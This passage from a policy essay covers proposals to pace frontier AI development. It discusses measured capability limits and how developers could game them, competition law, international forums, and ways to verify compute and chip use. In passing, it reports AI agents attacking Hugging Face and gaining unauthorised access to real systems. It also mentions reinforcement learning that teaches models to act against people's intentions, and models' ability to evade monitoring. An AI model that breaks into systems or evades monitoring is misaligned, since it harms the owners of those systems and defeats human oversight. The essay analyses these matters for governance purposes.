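But the proposal lacks parts that the race game shows are essential. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their post, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if outsiders judge the safeguards, but quite fair if each company judges its own. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its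 most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own scores. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that perplexity makes a poor limit on its own. It does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

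OpenAI's own scores support him. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could, with almost no effort, adjust the training to worsen the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z. It would comply with any limit and still be extremely useful. An auditor would spot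 that trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to game the measure.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica similarly wants to track monitoring and the share of development work that AI does (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

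Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies that stop training better models will keep finding better methods, so progress may be very fast once the limit ends or somebody steals the methods. They still think a limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since companies could improve the limit over time. That seems right for a temporary limit with auditors, because without auditors the careful companies would obey the limit while the others adjusted their scores.

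| Proposal | Who would measure | Who would enforce | What would bind a company outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing until governments agree on something |
| Amodei's law | Government agencies or licensed testers, with evaluators inside companies | Government, by blocking training or release | The law, if the company is within its reach |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers, as far as the proposal goes | Nobody | Nothing |
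| Kaplan's wider set of measures | Developers at first; public testers if combined with Amodei's law | Nobody, unless combined with Amodei's law | Nothing, unless combined with Amodei's law |

### Objections to pacing

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) also asks who would benefit most from the rules. The suspicion is reasonable, because compulsory tests and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, and a company that helps to write a threshold can choose one that suits its own models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who is on the other side of the regulatory debate, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse. But he objects to leaving the industry to police itself, especially under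 the guidance of the company that is winning.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A ceiling on capability hurts the leader most, because the leader reaches it first and rivals can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei would also apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, and would give the government power to stop Anthropic's own training. Capture is more likely in the details, such as who licenses the testers and how much a test costs. A follower could also object to waiting 90 days with a model no more capable than one its rivals had been using for months.

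Falling behind China is a separate worry. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would shrink by a quarter to a half, and a few such waits would eliminate it. Each wait should actually reduce the lead by less than this, for the reason already given, but the losses would still add up. Amodei proposes keeping export controls on chips and seeking an agreement with China. He opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. His plan therefore depends on either the lead or the agreement lasting, and American law cannot guarantee that either will.

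In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question how much attention the pace of capability improvements deserves. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can absorb attacks and failures. For example, its hospitals can work without their computers and its software companies repair flaws quickly.

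Resilience also has a practical advantage in a race because nobody needs a rival's consent to repair software. It helps against open-weight models and foreign developers, which an American speed limit would not reach. It offers less protection against a system that people can no longer control. The two approaches also partly depend on each other, because a 90-day wait helps much more if defenders spend it repairing the flaws the new model has found.

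### What competition law allows

An agreement between rival developers to slow down resembles the deals that competition law exists to prevent. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They weigh most other agreements case by case.

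Good intentions are a weak defence in competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Governments have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969, American carmakers settled a federal case over an alleged conspiracy to delay pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The carmakers were holding back a benefit to the public, whereas AI developers would be trying to prevent harm, but they would still have to convince a judge that the difference matters.

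Developers can already share information about flaws and attacks, develop common tests, and adopt safety standards through an open process that does not exclude competitors. They may jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Each may decide on its own to wait 14 days, as Anthropic did. The legal risk is much greater if they agree on release dates, the size of training runs or which customers to serve. Even a public offer to slow down if others do could attract the attention of US regulators, who sometimes treat an invitation to collude as an offence in itself. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

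Governments can lower this obstacle in several ways. The US Justice Department can review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, but private claimants can still sue for triple damages. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Congress could write a narrow exemption for AI safety or impose the wait by law. Imposing the wait would be the cleanest solution because companies that obey a law are not making a deal with each other. The law would also bind companies that had refused to join.

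If developers agree on a measured limit, an independent evaluator should collect the scores and publish only whether each company is within it. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing where rivals stand can intensify a race, and competition authorities dislike rivals exchanging detailed plans. Keeping the scores with the evaluator would reduce both problems, and the evaluator could still report a company that broke the agreement.

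## Coordinating between governments and through international bodies

A US law could make every American developer wait before using a new model to build the next one, but it could not bind Chinese developers. Governments are therefore in much the same race as companies, and it is harder for them to escape because no higher authority can inspect or fine them. A government accepts outside checks only by joining an agreement, which it can usually leave.

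### Jobs that need more than one government

A country can test models, punish careless developers and protect its own hospitals alone, but it needs other countries to set common standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in February that without a common baseline, regions would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards, which would raise costs and weaken safety (Global Issues, *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*, 2026).

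Once countries share standards, they can accept each other's test results (mutual recognition). If ten governments each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, the developer would wait 300 days, compared with 30 under mutual recognition. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Developers could take their models to the most lenient tester, so a country that accepts foreign results should be able to see the raw records and occasionally repeat a test.

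Warnings also have to cross borders, as Australia's three-month wait to hear about the Medicare breach showed. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and list joint exercises and the exchange of risk information between countries among the most evident gaps. If two governments agree to limit something, each needs a way to check that the other is complying.

States without a frontier developer need access to expertise and equipment. At the November summit in Barbados, participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund the pools jointly. Ministries would still need people who can test models, and in many countries such people are scarcer than chips.

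### Two plans for new institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts such jobs into eight functions and groups them into four model institutions. Its eleven contributors included Robert Trager of Oxford, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The last column below compares the four models with what exists now.

| Model | Main job | Precedent | Main difficulty | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
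|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on benefits and risks | The climate panel (IPCC) | Limited research; political pressure | The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology | None, though government institutes compare test methods |
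| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Recipients could misuse the systems or lack the infrastructure to use them | None; the regional GPU pools are only a proposal |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers models and computing power | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers | None, only shared research priorities |

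Governments have thus built the model that places no restrictions on anyone. Ho and colleagues were cautious about going further. They thought that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would help manage rivalry between states, but wrote only "maybe" on whether either was needed to make AI development safe.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is bolder and builds everything on computing power. He proposes four institutions:

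1. Domestic regulation would require developers to notify their government before a very large training run, and later perhaps to get its approval.
2. An International AI Agency would check that countries enforce such rules, and would also promote research and share benefits.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with certified rules import the most advanced chips. Belfield models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
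4. A public-private partnership led by the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs.

The chips agreement gives the agency its power, because a country that refused inspection would lose its supply of chips. This is plausible because few companies can make the necessary equipment. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

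However, the threat works only on countries that can buy the chips. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so China would lose little by staying out unless Washington offered to sell it more. China is also developing its own chips. The allied partnership could make matters worse, because Beijing might reasonably see it as a bid for dominance. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the partnership's last phase, and he expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

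Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A chips agreement could therefore delay a country's first dangerous model, but not for long.

### The forums of 2026

Governments used four main forums this year. Adding another 22 or so countries to any of the last three would change little, because those forums lack the countries and companies at the frontier.

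| Forum | Members | Mandate | Binding force | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July | Open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, academics and civil society | Discuss opportunities, capacity, safety and human rights | None | Nobody by rule, but the United States took part only at working level |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 founding states | In China's 2025 proposal: cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between countries, coordinate rules | The proposal included no power to enforce safety rules | The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
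| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Ask for compulsory testing, common standards and perhaps a new institution | None | The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India; no developer signed |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November | Six countries and ten companies at first | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts | None | The United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers |

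The Global Dialogue has the widest membership but has produced the least. About 1,500 delegates met for two days in Geneva, according to 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). The meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports. That wording is so general that it is hard to imagine a government objecting to it. The next session will be in New York.

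The September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is more specific. It asks companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would be close to Ho and colleagues' second model.

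*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 20 countries signed the call at first, rising to 21 a day later, and lists the powers that did not sign. Together, the signatories had at most 10% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters in 2025. The EU can demand tests from companies that want to sell there, but most of the other signatories are asking for rules that only someone else could apply to the leading developers.

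OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although the United States did not. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, a stage that most laws neglect. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository.

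Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and presumably they will decide when that is. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main such authority is in Washington, where the testing framework is voluntary and secret. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak to be effective. Like the Seoul commitments, it sets no common limits on risk.

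The list of signatories has also changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and says the list is open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. These three countries probably joined late. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version ends the list with risk management.

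### Where the main powers stand

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration still talks to other governments, as when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions. But it prefers to act through its own export controls and its agreements with American companies.

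China's government supports a central role for the UN and has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China particularly emphasises helping poorer countries develop AI. At the Global Dialogue, Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's scientific panel, said that many countries in the Global South lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and setting standards. He recommended that they use open-source AI to meet local needs, according to China's state news agency (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). This is good advice for many of those countries, and it would also help Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models.

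The EU has the strictest binding law of the four and also wants international rules. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September statement, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states were original signatories. France, which has the leading European developer, was not among them, but it organised the Paris Call two months later.

The UK has tried to act as a broker since the Bletchley summit. It did not sign the September statement, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the UK plans to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a sensible forum because its members include the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU. At least eight of its 19 member countries have signed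 either the September statement or the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any text. Both accepted non-binding G20 principles on AI in 2019.

American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. The agreement is still useful because neither government has much to gain from letting AI make that decision, so both have little reason to break it.

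A promise to report accidents could work similarly. Suppose a swarm of American agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese power company during a test. The Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether this was an accident or an act of war. Both governments would benefit from a direct line between their technical staff and an agreed format for reporting what the agents were and how to stop them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent incidents between their navies, although they remained enemies for almost two more decades. An arrangement for AI would not require either side to slow down or reveal how its models work.

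### A broad forum or a small group

A small group of states can reach a decision more easily than a large one. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, and the draft needs everyone's consent. Ten states would all accept it about 60% of the time, while all 193 UN members would do so about once in 20,000 attempts. Diplomats improve these odds by revising drafts and trading favours, but they often win consent by making the text vaguer. A small group can also discuss secrets more safely.

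The case for a broad forum is that most countries face risks from models they did not build and cannot control. Guterres said in Barbados that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In July he had described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

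The earlier invented example shows what goes wrong if those countries have no say. The developer's home country gained $1.5 billion from a release that cost the world a net $5 billion, so all other countries together lost $6.5 billion. A group made up only of countries with frontier developers could approve many such releases and consider each one a success.

The other countries could in principle pay the home country to hold the model back. Any payment between $1.5 billion and $6.5 billion would leave both sides better off. In practice, it would be hard to stop a government from threatening risky releases to get paid, and the countries at greatest risk may be too poor to contribute. It seems fairer for them to offer things they control, such as access to their markets, sites for data centres, or support for the home country's other diplomatic aims.

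Countries without frontier AI developers are also harmed when other governments restrict models as a precaution. In June, American export controls on two Anthropic models cut off users in Europe. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and other European users lost access abruptly, and that Europe had no say in the American decision and no right to appeal it. Even if the US government was right about the danger, a hospital or bank that depended on one of the models had no warning, and foreign governments had no one to ask for an exemption. Such episodes give countries a reason to want their own models, even weak ones, or to rely on open-weight models that nobody can switch off. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

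The September statement and the Paris Call don't really test the case for a small group, because they brought together willing states rather than the most capable ones. A group that could restrain frontier AI development would need at least the United States and China. The best arrangement would probably let those two and a few others negotiate the technical limits, and give everyone else specific rights: prompt warnings, access to the test results, notice before a government cuts off a model, and a vote on whether the arrangement continues. A broad forum is good at demanding such rights but much less suited to settling technical details, such as how many chips an inspector should examine.

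### Checking whether a rival complies

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Several methods could provide some of that evidence.

| Method | What it could show | How a state could cheat | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and governments | Planned training runs and test results | Leave out the forbidden run | Yes |
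| Satellite images and records of electricity use | That a large data centre exists | Use many small sites | Yes, but they don't show what the chips are computing |
| A register of chips, with random audits | Where the chips are | Use smuggled or unregistered chips | Partly, mostly for new chips |
| Inspections of data centres | Whether the chips are there and usage records are accurate | Hide a site or call it military | Technically, but rivals have not agreed to them |
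| Monitoring devices in the chips | Whether chips took part in a large training run | Tamper with them or use other chips | Not on a large scale |
| Examination of the models themselves | Whether a model is too dangerous | Show inspectors a weaker version | Not reliably |

Belfield describes a way to monitor hardware without seeing what it computes, taken from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If a country had declared a million chips and was secretly using 10,000 of them, an auditor who challenged 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. But this check would miss any secret chips that had never been on the register.

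The number of unregistered chips would therefore matter more than the number of puzzles. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip, can do very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a small hidden stock would be slow to produce a frontier model. A hundred thousand would need only 29 days, but they would draw more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Newer chips are faster, so these margins are shrinking.

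A limit on training would also miss other ways to break an agreement. A state could improve an existing model with further training, which may need less computing power. It could also steal a rival's weights or discover a better algorithm, and inspectors have no way to track new ideas. Checking a model's behaviour is even harder, because it has the same problems as any alignment test and a government could keep its most dangerous model away from the inspectors.

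Mistrust makes even the feasible methods difficult. A monitoring device that sends data to an American auditor could also send it to American spies, or switch the chip off in a crisis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied installing any. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about a company's methods or a government's military work. Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An exemption for military sites could therefore end up covering everything the agreement was meant to restrict.

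Rival governments could begin with checks that reveal little sensitive information. They could exchange lists of their largest data centres and compare them with satellite images, then jointly design and build a monitoring device that both sides' engineers could take apart. These steps would show whether larger agreements were possible, though they would not be enough to verify a ban on dangerous models. They would be worth taking before anyone needed them, because nobody can design a device that both sides trust in a few weeks.

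### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. States declare what they have, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. Plutonium is radioactive, hard to make and impossible to copy. The agency treats eight kilograms of it as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb.

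Model weights have none of these properties. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so an inspector who arrives after training may be too late. Chips are a better equivalent of nuclear material because they are physical and few companies can make them. But finding chips is weaker evidence of danger than finding highly enriched uranium in an unexpected place, because a chip that trains a dangerous model can also run a shopping website.

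Nuclear inspectors have also failed to detect undeclared activity, which is where AI inspection would be weakest. In the 1980s, they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while the country ran a secret weapons programme. They discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997, 40 years after its founding, the IAEA wrote a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access to check for undeclared activities, but it applies only to states that accept it.

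The most important difference is who gets inspected. The NPT does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the inspections that other members must. A similar "IAEA for AI" would exempt the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. It might still help stop the spread of dangerous models, but it would not restrain the race to build the most advanced ones.

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer parallel. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles. Each sent inspectors to watch the other do it and to monitor the gates of a missile factory for years afterwards. They were still rivals, but each believed the missiles made it less safe. That belief is mostly missing for AI. Today's rival governments see frontier models as a source of wealth and military strength as well as a danger. Better inspection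 equipment could remove a good excuse for refusing an agreement, but it cannot make them want one.

### A global framework within a year

On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Governments could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that the makers of AI should be as accountable as those of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power.

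His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Governments could plausibly meet the request in form by November 2027 by agreeing on a standard incident report, a list of emergency contacts, and a minimum set of tests for hacking and biological weapons. The May session of the Global Dialogue and the UK's G20 presidency both fall within the year. Meeting the request in substance would be much harder, because independent oversight with access to American and Chinese developers would require both governments to change their positions.

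The smaller package would still be worthwhile. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes Guterres's view that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". A country without its own testers would benefit from knowing that a model had passed a test the country understood. But it would be a mistake to call the package a global framework and stop there, because the most capable unreleased models would remain under their developers' control.

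### Whether progress needs a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, once the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The response to Chernobyl offers some support for this. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union signed the convention, even though it had at first said nothing about the explosion.

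Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested the argument Chatham House published in March. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the September statement referred to AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The incidents therefore seem to have helped produce the statement, and perhaps the Paris Call, but they did not produce binding international rules. Chatham House could fairly reply that the incidents were not bad enough, but that makes the argument hard to disprove, because any crisis that doesn't lead to change can be called too small.

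Larger disasters do not reliably bring countries together either. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and by then the United States had announced it would leave the World Health Organization. A crisis can also destroy trust. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, its government might blame a rival and retaliate before anyone had established what happened. And if people permanently lost control of a system, governments might have no chance to learn from the disaster.

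The Chernobyl convention came quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting cross-border accidents the year before. Governments can prepare for AI accidents now, at little cost. They could draft an agreement on notifying each other, choose who would take calls at night, and rehearse with an invented accident. If Chatham House is right, this preparation will determine how well governments use the crisis when it comes, and even if it is wrong, they will have a warning system a few years earlier than they otherwise would.
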